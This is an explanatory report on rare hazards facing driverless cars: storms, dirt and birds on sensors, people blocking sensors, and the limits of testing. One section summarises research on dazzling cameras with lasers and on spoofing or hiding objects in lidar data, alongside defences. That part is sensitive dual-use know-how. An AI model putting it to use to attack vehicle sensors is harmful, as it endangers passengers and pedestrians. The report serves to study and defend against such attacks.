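The storm affects far more cars than the flash or the surge. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* lists reduced grip, reflections from wet roads, droplets and dirt on the sensors, and mist and rain that alter sensor data. Waymo's cars use their cameras, lidar and radar to estimate how bad the weather is, partly from raindrops on the sensor windows.

Reduced grip can cost more distance than the lost frames. The braking distance is

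speed² ÷ (2 × friction × g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a friction value of 0.7, reasonable for dry asphalt, a car at 30 miles an hour stops in about 13 metres. With 0.4, a plausible value for a wet road, it needs about 23. The extra 10 metres is nearly four times the distance travelled during two lost frames, and it applies to every hard stop until the road dries. A car that slows down for the rain also travels less far during a flash.

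Storms also change how others on the road behave. Holle describes a dog in Ontario that ran into the road, frightened by thunder and lightning. A van stopped suddenly for it, and the school bus behind braked hard and tipped into a ditch with 30 students on board.

Lightning can also cut the power to traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it told Fortune (2025) that the scale of a San Francisco power failure had created unusual conditions. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that standing water from heavy rain left several Waymo cars stuck there in November 2026.

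Companies can keep their cars away from many of these hazards. Waymo (2019) said it designed its cars to detect sudden extreme weather and stop safely until conditions improved. It also pauses whole fleets, as it did in the Bay Area before a storm later that November (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Parked cars are less likely to crash in a thunderstorm, but they also record little lightning from the road, so the lack of reported lightning failures may partly reflect how few miles driverless cars have driven in thunderstorms.

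## Lasers that blind, damage or deceive sensors

A laser's beam is narrow, so a small laser nearby can put far more light into a single camera than a distant lightning flash can. Lasers can affect a driverless car in three ways. Dazzle spoils a camera's picture until the beam moves away. Pixel damage is permanent and happens when the beam is strong enough to burn the image sensor. Lidar deception adds objects to the lidar's data or removes them, without damaging the sensor.

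### What the light does to each sensor

A lens focuses a distant laser to a very small spot. In the camera modelled in *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (Peng, Fleet and colleagues, 2024), the spot is about four pixels across, and losing the dozen or so pixels inside it would hardly matter. Dazzle covers much more of the picture because some of the light bounces between surfaces inside the lens, and some scatters off dirt, scratches and grease on the glass, so the same beam hides more of the road when the lens is dirty. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) describes the halos, streaks and haze that this stray light produces.

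Damage takes far more light. Both studies put the damage threshold of silicon image sensors at roughly a million to a billion times the level at which they saturate, so a beam can white out part of a picture while being much too weak to harm the camera. The lens makes damage more likely by concentrating the light. Suppose a lens 5 millimetres across focuses a beam that fills it to a spot 0.01 millimetres across. Ignoring losses, the light on each unit of area increases by a factor of

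(5 ÷ 0.01)² = 250,000

A lidar can meet eye-safety limits and still ruin a camera. The limits mainly protect the retina, where the eye's lens would focus the beam. Some lidars use infrared wavelengths that the watery front part of the eye absorbs before they reach the retina, so they can safely use more power and detect objects farther away. A camera's lens is made of glass or plastic, which lets much of that light through to the sensor.

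A laser deceives a lidar through timing rather than heat. A simple lidar registers any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is detecting echoes, so light from another laser can produce a point in empty space. Enough of this light can also mask the weaker real echoes, making points disappear from the point cloud.

### Lasers that nobody aimed at a car

In 2025, a Reddit user filmed the roof-mounted lidar of a Volvo EX90 with an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Coloured specks appeared on the screen and disappeared only when the user zoomed out and the phone switched to another camera. PetaPixel's *Lidar Lasers on Volvo SUV Fries Smartphone Camera Sensor* explains that the laser had damaged the phone's telephoto sensor. The wide-angle camera, which has its own sensor, showed no sign of damage.

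Volvo's website already warned, "Do not point a camera directly at the lidar." The company told Ismail, who covered the case in *Volvo EX90’s Lidar Sensor Will Fry Your Phone’s Camera* (2025), that close-ups were the problem and that a lens filter or cover could help. Lidars differ in their power and in the kind of infrared they emit, so Ismail is too broad in calling the risk inherent to lidar. Volvo has since said it will drop lidar from the EX90 because of a dispute with its supplier, according to Smy of the Australian site CarExpert.

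If lidar can burn a phone's camera, it might also burn the cameras of the car behind. Ismail suggests that reversing cameras are at less risk because they typically have ultra-wide-angle lenses. Optics supports this because wide-angle lenses have short focal lengths. At the same f-number (the ratio of focal length to opening), a lens with a quarter of the focal length is a quarter as wide and collects a sixteenth of the light, which it focuses to a spot of about the same size. By the same argument, any long-lens camera that a driverless car uses to see far ahead would be at greater risk. Neither outlet reports a case of one car's lidar damaging another car's camera.

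Laser light shows can also damage cameras by accident. PetaPixel had previously reported two cases of lasers ruining a camera sensor, one at a party and one at a concert. A beam could also hit a robotaxi collecting passengers outside an open-air concert, though the car would probably be farther from the laser than the people filming in the crowd.

Lidars can also interfere with each other, because one car's pulses may reach another car's lidar and create false points. These are usually easy to filter out because they scatter and rarely form the outline of an object. If a lidar waits for echoes from up to 500 metres away and the other car's pulses arrive at random moments, the chance that a second false point lands within half a metre of the first is about 1 in 500.

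Reflective surfaces can produce false lidar data without a second laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirror-like surfaces to add objects to lidar data and remove them, which caused hazardous driving in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. They studied the mirrors as an attack, but glass buildings and polished lorries could reflect a lidar's pulses in the same way.

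### From the laboratory bench to a moving car

*Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) summarises the first experiments. Petit and colleagues (2015) shone light at a widely used driving camera. In some cases, bursts of light left the camera unable to detect objects for up to six seconds while its automatic exposure settled. However, the light worked only within two metres, and the evaluation used a simulated setting with low-quality images. Yan and colleagues (2016) used a laser to blind a camera completely for about three seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 40 metres in that time, compared with 2.7 metres during the two frames lost to lightning.

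Petit and colleagues also made a lidar report nonexistent objects 20 to 50 metres away, but they could not make the false points appear closer to the lidar than their own equipment was. Another team later overcame that limit and blinded a lidar across part of its view.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes several attempts to inject false lidar points into the perception software of Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. None made Apollo detect an obstacle, because a real car a few metres ahead returns many more points, over a much wider angle, than the researchers could inject. They then used full knowledge of Apollo's neural network to work out which few points would mislead it. Modas and colleagues give the success rate as 75% for a false vehicle five metres ahead, though the test did not involve a car on a road.

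Other researchers have since attacked different parts of the driving system. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) extends lidar deception to localisation, the software that works out where the car is. If that software places the car a metre to the left of its true position, the car may steer out of its lane even though it detects every object correctly. A single flashlight at the roadside was enough to corrupt a map that software was building from camera images.

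In the most realistic test so far, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues targeted the lidar of a car moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, from as far as 110 metres away. They hid a pedestrian from the object detector in at least 96% of attempts until the car was 20 metres away. By the braking formula used for wet roads, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour needs about 20 metres to stop on dry asphalt, excluding reaction time.

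The team also tested a vehicle driven by Autoware. In one trial, the vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and hit it at about 5 kilometres an hour. In another, it stopped for a wall that existed only in the lidar data. The tests used expensive equipment and took place at night on a private road, and the vehicle relied on lidar to detect obstacles. A robotaxi with several kinds of sensor is a harder target, but nobody has published a comparable test on one.

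In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks to find out how often an error in the sensor data would affect braking or steering. Many errors would not. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, so an attacker usually has to keep up the deception for several frames. The nearby objects that make a car brake hard are also hard to hide or fake, because they fill more pixels and return more lidar points. The review also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combined its sensors, so the high success rates in this field mostly apply to one sensor working alone.

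### Protecting the cameras

The simplest protection is a second camera with an overlapping view. If a narrow beam hits only one camera, the driving system can ignore that camera's image and use the other. The cameras have to be far enough apart that the beam does not cover both. Overlap works less well when a long-range camera's only backup is a wide-angle one, because a distant pedestrian may be only a few pixels tall in the wide-angle image.

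A filter can block infrared light before it reaches the sensor, with little effect on the picture. Visible lasers are harder to filter out because a car's camera needs red, amber and green light to read traffic signals. Engineers have also tried coatings, liquid crystals that darken under strong light, and shorter exposures. Peng and colleagues found that no existing method combined a fast response, protection across many colours and a good picture.

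Their own design changes the optics and then repairs the image with software. A transparent plate next to the lens, called a phase mask, bends incoming light so that a laser spreads over many hundreds of pixels instead of a spot four pixels wide. This greatly reduces the peak intensity, and it works instantly because the plate has no moving parts or electronics. The plate also blurs the rest of the picture. A neural network then fills in the saturated areas, removes the blur and reduces the noise.

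The team trained its networks on 10,000 ordinary images with simulated laser dazzle added, then tested them on 7,000 more simulated images with lasers up to a million times the saturation level. They scored each result for structural similarity to the true scene, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares two versions of the network.

| Version | Score in simulation | Score in the laboratory |
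|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Most elaborate | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The version that did better in simulation did worse with a real camera. It left ghost patterns in the picture, probably because the simulation omitted reflections inside the lens. The laboratory evidence is also limited. It comes from two pictures of a single scene, one with the laser and one without, and the laser reached only about 10,000 times the saturation level.

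Peng, Gemar and colleagues designed the mask and the network together in their later system, NeuSee. It handles lasers of any visible colour, simulates flare from dirty lenses and improves the restored image by 10.1% over the earlier mask. All of its results come from simulation.

Speed is another obstacle. The 2024 system restores 25 images a second, but each is only 256 by 256 pixels. A camera with 8 million pixels would produce about 120 times as much data per frame.

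A more serious problem for driving is that saturated pixels contain no record of the street, so the network fills the gap with something plausible. It may show empty road where a child is standing. A driving system could safely use the parts of the image that the network has only sharpened, but it should treat the filled-in parts as unseen, like the space behind a parked van.

### Protecting the lidar

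Pulse coding helps a lidar distinguish its own light from other light. Many newer lidars randomly vary the intervals between their pulses, so a false echo prepared in advance arrives at the wrong moment and appears as scattered noise. Some also send pulses in a pattern known as a fingerprint and discard any return that lacks it. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars interfering with each other, and protection against attackers was a side benefit.

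Coding works better against false objects than against missing ones, because it lets the lidar reject a foreign pulse but cannot recover a real echo that other light has overwhelmed. Sato and colleagues still hid objects from lidars with fingerprinting. Coding also would not detect the mirrors that Yahia and colleagues used, because a mirror returns the lidar's own light, which carries the correct pattern.

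Software can also check whether the data makes physical sense. A real van blocks the pulses that hit it, so the lidar receives no points from the wall behind it. If those points still appear, the van is probably fake. Real vehicles also cannot appear from nowhere or jump sideways between frames. Zhang and colleagues think such checks work best outdoors, where there is plenty of detail to compare.

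An object removed from the lidar data leaves subtler evidence. Removing a pedestrian's points does not reveal the road behind the pedestrian, so the data should contain a gap or a patch of noise there. The driving system can slow the car until it has identified what is there. But lidar also gets no return from open sky and little from dark, distant surfaces, so a gap is only a reason for caution.

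Comparing the lidar with the cameras and radar catches errors that look reasonable in one sensor's data, but engineers still have to decide what the car should do when the readings conflict. If the car brakes whenever any one sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker cannot hide a pedestrian by blinding the lidar alone, but can stop the car by making one sensor detect a fake obstacle. Requiring two sensors to detect the obstacle prevents these false stops but puts a pedestrian hidden from the lidar in danger. A reasonable compromise is to slow down gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard when a second confirms it, provided that the obstacle is still far enough away.

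Combining sensors can create new weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack that altered only the lidar data, but made it dominate the combined result. In their own experiment, they delayed the lidar data by one second before a widely used detector merged it with the camera images, and the detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Checking the age of each sensor's data is an easy precaution against such delays.

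### Attacks outside the laboratory

There seem to be no documented laser attacks on a driverless car in public service. Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, reviewed 184 papers and reported no significant cyberattack of any kind on a public programme by then. They also found little connection between academic research and manufacturers' security work. Sato and colleagues did warn companies that use lidar about their results before publishing.

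Even human drivers rarely crash because of lasers. Lasers aimed at drivers have contributed to perhaps two or three well-documented crashes since 2000, and a few other cases are unverified. In one case, a man in San Bernardino County, California, overtook a woman, braked in front of her and shone a green laser pointer into her eyes. She could not see and ran into the back of his car.

An attack on a camera may also go unnoticed. If a beam dazzles one of 13 cameras for two seconds and the car keeps driving, nobody outside the company is likely to hear of it. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that lasers have not caused serious crashes of driverless cars, but weak evidence that nobody has tried to attack one with a laser.

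People who want to stop a driverless car have so far preferred cruder methods than lasers. Safe Home Alabama's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* describes nearly two dozen attacks over two years in Chandler, near Phoenix, where Waymo began testing its vans in 2017. In Denver, police believe that one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars at least 30 times since the service opened in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) describes how he pulls his car in front of them and sets out traffic cones, which the software treats as marking areas it must not enter. Placing a cone takes no technical skill and stops the car for longer than a few seconds of laser dazzle would.

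### When someone chooses the moment

The Denver case also shows why past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks. If events happen independently and at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in m miles is

e^(−r × m)

This falls to 5% when r × m is about 3. A company that has recorded no laser attacks in 270 million miles could therefore be 95% confident that they happen less than once in 90 million miles. Stumpf says Waymo's cars add about 4 million miles a week, so the company should expect no more than one attack about every 22 weeks.

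The calculation works for lightning in a given city and season, but attacks violate both assumptions. One egging made the next more likely because the same man was free to do it again, and he did so seven times in October alone. The rate also depended on his decision to start, which could not have been predicted from earlier mileage.

An attacker can also make each event more harmful by choosing when it happens. Suppose two seconds of dazzle would cause a crash at only one in a thousand moments, such as when a pedestrian is stepping out and no other sensor has detected them. Accidental dazzle would then cause a crash about once in a thousand times. An attacker watching the street could wait for a dangerous moment, so each attack would be more likely to cause a crash. If the method works, the attacker can repeat it on thousands of cars with the same sensors and software, and other people can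 copy it.

Under the car security standard ISO/SAE 21434, security engineers therefore judge how difficult an attack would be by factors such as the expertise, equipment and access it would require. By that measure, hiding a pedestrian from a moving car's lidar is still difficult, while aiming a laser pointer at a camera is easy but usually achieves little. Engineers need to review these ratings regularly because equipment becomes cheaper and published research reduces the expertise required.

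Engineers should still include attacks in the long tail when deciding what the car must handle. The car should respond to a dazzled camera in much the same way whether the light came from a concert or a prankster, and developers can train and test on both together. But engineers should leave attacks out of any calculation that multiplies miles driven by a past rate to show that the remaining risk is small enough.

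### Laws written with a driver in mind

Britain's *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018* makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to shine a laser towards a moving vehicle if the beam dazzles or distracts "a person with control of the vehicle", or is likely to. A driverless car may have nobody on board who fits that description, so someone who blinds only its cameras might not be committing this offence. For aircraft, the Act also covers people on board who monitor the controls, but it has no similar provision for cars. Newer British legislation on automated vehicles may cover some laser attacks, but only those in which the attacker endangers road users and thereby causes an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

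American cases raise a similar difficulty. Police cited the man in San Bernardino County for brandishing a weapon, a charge better suited to threatening a person than a camera. In Denver, the district attorney's office declined to charge the egg-thrower because the eggs did no damage, though Tangermann reports that Waymo put its costs at about $2,000 and that officials were looking for another legal way to stop him. By the same reasoning, dazzling a camera with a laser might not be a crime against property, even at a busy junction, unless it burned the camera's pixels.

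## Birds and dirt on the sensor

Laser dazzle ends when the beam moves away, but dirt stays on a lens until rain, a wiper or a person removes it. Dirt is also far more common, because any car used outdoors collects insects, mud and bird droppings. A driverless car has nobody on board whose job is to notice a dirty lens and wipe it.

### Why a speck on the lens hides so much

An object hides more of the view the wider it is and the closer it is to the camera. A lorry 2.5 metres wide and 40 metres ahead covers less than 4 degrees. A one-centimetre-wide bird dropping can cover far more if it lands on the clear window just in front of a camera.

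Light from each point on the street enters through the whole width of the lens opening, so dirt hides some directions completely and only dims others. Let w be the width of the dirt, D the width of the opening and d the distance between them. The two angles are

completely hidden = 2 × arctan((w − D) ÷ 2d)

at least partly dimmed = 2 × arctan((w + D) ÷ 2d)

A 10-millimetre dropping that sits 10 millimetres in front of a 5-millimetre opening completely hides 28 degrees of the view, nearly eight times the angle that the lorry hides. It blocks at least some of the light across 74 degrees.

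A speck of dirt narrower than the lens opening can't completely hide anything from the camera. On a 5-millimetre opening, a 2-millimetre speck blocks at most (2 ÷ 5)², or 16%, of the light from any direction. Because the camera focuses on the distant road, the speck appears as a faint smudge with no clear outline. Hundreds of specks together make the whole picture hazy.

Dirt also moves with the car, so a dropping covers the same part of the picture in every frame. A parked van, by contrast, hides a cyclist only until the car has driven far enough for its cameras to see past the van. A dropping is most dangerous when the car and a cyclist are on a collision course and both keep a steady speed and direction, because the cyclist then stays at the same angle from the car and can remain hidden until very close.

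Dirt rarely blocks a human driver's view because the driver sits well back from the windscreen. AutoVision News' *Sensor Cleaning Tech* notes that a person can look round a squashed insect, but a single splat may obscure a sensor's small, fixed lens.

### A bird, a dropping and a cover

A live bird is the briefest of these blockages. It would most likely land while the car was parked or waiting at a light, since the wind on the roof at 30 miles an hour makes a poor perch. But suppose that a bird blocks the front camera for five seconds at that speed. The car covers

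13.4 m/s × 5 s = 67 m

This is about 25 times the distance covered during the two frames lost to lightning. The gap is too long for tracking software to bridge. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres in that time, enough to cross two lanes.

Other sensors with overlapping views recover much of what a blocked camera misses. Waymo relies on lidar and radar when something limits a camera's view, but the car still needs another camera to see any traffic light. Waymo's newer Ojai van has 13 cameras, compared with 29 on the older Jaguar, according to eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US*. The new cameras record more detail, but each covers a larger share of the surroundings on average, so a bird on one can hide more.

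Amazon's Zoox puts a pod of sensors at each corner of its vehicle. Each pod has a 270-degree view, according to The Robot Report, and the vehicle's body blocks a different quarter of the horizon for each pod. Every distant point is therefore visible to three pods, and to at least two if a bird covers one. Fewer pods can see objects close beside the vehicle.

No known public report describes a live bird blocking a driverless car's camera, so the example is hypothetical. California and federal rules require companies to report crashes that cause death, injury or property damage, according to the insurance-funded safety group IIHS. A bird that sits on a camera and flies away causes none of these, so crash records would be unlikely to include it.

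A bird dropping can stay on a camera lens for days. Water may rinse off a fresh one, but a wiper can smear one that is half dry. The smear may let through more light than the original patch did, but blur more of the picture.

A person can block a lens completely with a hand, tape or a bag. Washers and wipers cannot remove a cover that someone is holding in place, and the person can move on to the next sensor. But software should recognise a completely black daytime picture more easily than a smear.

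### Keeping the sensors clean

To study the problem, Ford's engineers consulted a zoologist, built a "bug launcher" to fire real insects at sensors at high speed, and smeared synthetic bird droppings on camera lenses, according to Krishnan's *Self-Driving Bugaloo*. Ford Authority (2019) reported on the work that September.

The engineers first tried to keep insects off the lenses. Ford housed the sensors in a rooftop structure it called the tiara, which had slots that directed air past each camera lens as the car moved. This "air curtain" pushed the "vast majority" of insects aside, though Krishnan gives no percentage. When insects still hit a lens, software identified the dirty lens, a nozzle sprayed it with washer fluid, and another stream of air dried it. Ford drove a test car through swarms of insects in a Michigan forest and fitted the system to its test fleet in four American cities.

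An air curtain that depends on the car's movement cannot protect a parked car from a bird overhead. Waymo's *Guided by the flow* (2023) explains that it also works better on small particles than on large ones, because heavier particles change direction less easily. At 30 miles an hour, a fog droplet a hundredth of a millimetre wide follows a change in the airflow within roughly 3 millimetres. A drizzle drop ten times as wide needs about 15 centimetres, and has probably hit the sensor by then. Waymo uses wipers and puffs of air for the larger particles.

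Waymo's *Sensing in the rain. The limits of self-driving in sunny California* (2016) mentions a wiper on the dome that held its sensors. Digital Trends describes a later version for bird droppings, which sprayed the lidar dome from small jets before two wipers cleaned it. By 2021, Waymo had added water-repellent films and a pulsed air puffer, according to its *A fog blog*. Such coatings wear off, as Deane noted in 2018 in *To avoid driving blind, AVs will have to clear blocked sensors*. Deane was the technology chief of a company that developed sensor-cleaning equipment, so he had an interest in alternatives to coatings, but road grit and repeated wiping would plausibly damage any thin film.

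Waymo protects every sensor on its current generation of cars and can adapt the cleaning equipment for colder cities. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says automatic cleaning and heating keep the sensors clear without the car having to pull over. SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming* lists wipers and stronger heaters among the preparations for snow.

A dirty camera is a bigger problem for Tesla because its cars have no lidar to fall back on. Carscoops reported that the company had added rear and side camera washers to the Model Ys in its robotaxi pilot. On 10 March 2026, an observer filmed washers spraying the side, door-pillar and rear cameras of Cybercabs at the Texas factory (Tesla North, *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas*, 2026). Two months later, Tesla received a patent for a small curved wiper that sweeps over a lens like an eyelid,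 though the wiper may never be fitted to a car.

According to Electrek's *Tesla patents camera wiper for self-driving*, privately owned Model Ys lack the side and rear washers, and their owners often get warnings about obstructed cameras in rain, snow or dust. Those owners can get out and wipe the lens. The missing washers also mean that a private Model Y running Tesla's software is not equivalent to one of the company's robotaxis.

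Cleaning a lens also blocks its view. If a wiper takes half a second to cross the lens, a car going 30 miles an hour meanwhile travels 6.7 metres. Cameras with overlapping views should therefore not be cleaned at the same time. The descriptions from Ford, Waymo and Tesla give no figures for how long a wash takes or how often it leaves the lens dirty, so outsiders cannot compare the systems.

### How software finds the dirt

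Ford's system and Tesla's patented wiper start cleaning when software detects a problem. A car that washes its lenses on a timer wastes fluid on clean ones and may drive for minutes with a dirty one.

As the car drives, the street moves through the picture but a dropping stays in the same place, so one way for software to detect it is to look for areas that hardly change over several seconds while everything around them does. This doesn't work when the car is stationary, and the software has to ignore parts of the car's own body that are always in view.

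Neural networks can also learn to recognise dirt. The best-known public collection of examples is WoodScape, from the car-parts supplier Valeo. Valeo has released 5,000 of the collection's 76,448 images of dirty and clean views. People labelled each part of each image as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. A thin layer of dust might count as transparent, water drops as semi-transparent, and mud or a leaf as opaque.

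In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained nine kinds of network to label each pixel of the released images. The best design labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. An earlier Valeo system, which classified small square tiles instead of pixels, scored 87.4%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Valeo trained and tested its system on the full collection.

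The researchers also found that Valeo had taken the pictures in sequences of seven or eight nearly identical frames and put frames from the same sequence in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore score well by memorizing scenes. The researchers made a new split that kept each sequence together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. They also found that about 2,600 images, more than half of those released, had labels that were wrong, unclear or inconsistent. Most of the problems involved distinguishing the transparent class from the semi-transparent one.

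Removing the wrong and unclear labels from the training set made little difference to accuracy. Also removing the inconsistent labels made most networks less accurate, probably because too few images remained. The researchers did not change the test labels, so some of the remaining 6% may be labelling mistakes.

Even a perfectly measured 94% would be a poor guide to how the software performs on the road. The network could miss a splat covering 1% of the picture and lose only one percentage point, even though the splat could hide a distant pedestrian. WoodScape's pictures are also much dirtier than those from normal driving, with some kind of dirt on about 61% of their pixels. On a working car, nearly every picture is clean, so false alarms matter more. If a camera took 10 pictures a second and the detector wrongly reported dirt in one in a thousand, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour.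 The software can reduce false alarms by waiting until several pictures in a row show dirt in the same place, but the car keeps moving while it waits.

A uniform blur is probably harder to detect than a dark patch. The patch contrasts with the clear picture around it and stays still while the street moves. A thin film over the whole lens leaves no clear area for comparison, and the picture may look like one taken in mist. Human labellers disagreed most about dirt they could see through, which indirectly supports this. Beránek and colleagues did not test uniform blur separately.

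The blur also degrades detection gradually. The software detects nothing behind an opaque patch and can treat that area as unseen, but through a blurred lens it may still recognise a nearby car with confidence while missing a cyclist farther away. Comparing the picture with another camera's or with lidar data can reveal the loss. Detecting such losses is part of the wider problem of how a driving system judges its own reliability.

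Adding artificial damage, such as blur, to clean images avoids disputes over labels because researchers know exactly where the damage is and how strong it is. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies controlled corruptions to real driving footage in this way. However, a simulated smear may lack the texture and glare of a real one.

### People who cover the sensors

On the night of 3 February 2024, someone in San Francisco blocked the sensors of a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno and his husband. The couple felt trapped and unsure what to do. Waymo's support staff advised them to stay in the car, and the person left after a few minutes. This account comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 853*, which relies on a single local news report.

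A sensor washer would have made no difference here. Stopping is the cautious response to blocked sensors, but it left the passengers next to the person who had blocked them. A human driver could have judged whether that person was playing a prank or threatening the passengers, and perhaps reversed away.

According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13948* (2026), a pedestrian walked up to a Waymo waiting at a red light in Los Angeles in January 2026 and briefly made contact with its front right sensor. The Waymo and an SUV then collided.

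In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel, a group protesting against plans to expand robotaxi services in San Francisco, put traffic cones on the bonnets of cars run by Waymo and its then rival Cruise. The cars stopped and generally stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. A cone on the bonnet leaves most of the sensors with a clear view, so the cars probably stopped because their software detected an object directly in front of them. Sensor-cleaning hardware cannot solve this, and software that ignored objects so close to the car could endanger a child standing against the bumper.

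### Birds in the road

A bird in the road leaves the sensors clear, but the software has to detect it, predict whether it will fly away and decide whether to brake. In the late 2010s, the start-up nuTonomy reportedly found that Boston's seagulls would not move out of the way of its quiet electric test cars, and programmed the cars to creep forward until the birds left. Echodyne's *All the things that still baffle self-driving cars, starting with seagulls* takes its title from the story. The story remains an anecdote, with no published count of how often the birds stopped a car.

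More recent incidents appear in the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. In November 2025, a Waymo leaving a San Francisco intersection slowed for a flock of birds flying low across the street, and an SUV ran into the back of it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-12061* (2025). NHTSA's *Report 30270-13486* (2025) describes a crash the following month, in which another Waymo in the city detected that it had hit a flying bird, stopped while entering an intersection and was hit by the car behind. Nobody reported an injury in either crash, but a vehicle had to be towed after each one.

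These are Waymo's own accounts, and they don't establish who was at fault. A driver who follows at a safe distance should be able to stop when the car in front does. But a small bird usually does little harm to a car, and few human drivers would stop in an intersection after hitting one. Caution is reasonable if the software can't identify what the car has hit, because a much more serious collision could cause the same bump.

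In March 2026, a car from the self-driving company Avride approached a duck lying in the road in Austin, Texas, drove straight on and killed it, according to NHTSA's *Report 31101-14654* (2026). Other details are disputed. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a resident who said that the car, which had a person in the driver's seat, had just run a stop sign and did not slow down. Avride said its data showed that the car had stopped at every stop sign. The company temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the nearby lake.

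The car was travelling at 15 miles an hour, according to the crash report. A car can stop from that speed in a little over 3 metres on dry asphalt, so Avride's car could probably have stopped if the software had detected the duck in time and braked. Avride has not said publicly whether the software missed the duck or detected it and planned to keep driving. Better perception would help in the first case, but in the second, engineers would have to change how the planning software treats small animals.

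## Why no test programme can list every rare event

Once a car has killed a duck, its developer can add ducks to the tests. Nobody can do this for an event that has not happened yet and that nobody has imagined. The argument that testing will always miss some of these events has four steps:

1. There are too many kinds of rare event for anyone to name them all.
2. Most kinds are too rare to turn up during testing.
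3. Fixing the kinds that do turn up leaves the others unchanged.
4. A car that has passed every test therefore still carries some risk from events that nobody tested.

How much risk remains depends mostly on the third step.

### Too many kinds to name

Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes, and many of his examples are local customs. Some residents put chairs in the road to reserve parking spaces. Students get off a bus and run across a busy street because a university class starts in a few minutes. He also wonders whether a car would treat a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it as a pedestrian or a stop sign.

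Ordinary features also combine in a vast number of ways. Suppose engineers describe every situation by ten features, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, and each feature has ten possible values. That makes 10 billion combinations. Even if every one of Waymo's 270 million driverless miles had brought a new combination, its cars would have met fewer than 3% of them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, relate this to the curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data needed often grows exponentially with the number of features. Most combinations are harmless, but engineers can't always tell in advance which ones aren't.

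A test programme can name a category of event without listing every case in it. Every developer has foreseen roadworks, yet *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a persistent cause of failure for commercial driving systems. Temporary lanes are laid out differently at each site, and recording enough of them with specially equipped cars is expensive.

### Two worlds with equally frequent hazards

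Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared what a billion miles of testing would achieve in two imagined worlds. Dividing his distances by 100 makes the comparison easier to follow. In the first world, there are 100 kinds of hazard, and each occurs once per million miles on average. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per billion miles. The overall rate is the same:

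100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 10,000

A car in either world therefore meets a hazard about every 10,000 miles. Suppose a company drives 10 million miles in each world and then successfully fixes every kind of hazard its cars have met.

If hazards occur at random, the chance that a particular kind has not turned up is e^(−r × m), where r is its rate per mile and m is the number of miles driven. That chance is about 0.005% in the first world, where r × m is 10, and about 99% in the second, where r × m is 0.01.

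| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 100 | 100,000 |
| Hazards met in testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different kinds met | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Share of the risk left after the fixes | About 0.005% | About 99% |
| Average miles between hazards after the fixes | About 220 million | About 10,100 |

Engineers in the second scenario fix nearly ten times as many problems, but their car is hardly any safer. They would need to drive about 690 million miles to halve the risk and 4.6 billion to remove 99% of it. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy-tailed distribution like this could prevent the simple approach of driving, finding failures and fixing them from working.

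The calculation assumes that fixing one kind of hazard doesn't help with any other. This is often too pessimistic, since training on fire engines parked across a lane probably helps with ambulances too. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into groups of ten, and fixing one kind in a group fixes all ten. The same testing would then remove about 9.5% of the risk instead of 1%. With 1,000 kinds in each group, there would be only 100 groups, each occurring once per million miles, and the second world would be like the first.

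So the value of testing depends on how widely each fix applies, and no published figure establishes that for a real driving system. Waymo says edge cases are becoming less frequent, which suggests that its fixes apply fairly widely. Koopman, however, suspects that once an end-to-end network has learned an unwanted behaviour, engineers may struggle to find the training data to correct it. He also points out that the world keeps changing, so new kinds of event appear while engineers are fixing the old ones.

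### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company can use its test log to get some idea of how many kinds of hazard it has yet to encounter. If almost every kind in the log appears only once, that suggests many more have yet to appear, whereas fewer are likely to be missing if each kind appears about ten times.

The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula, which Good published in 1953. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing estimate is

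chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events recorded

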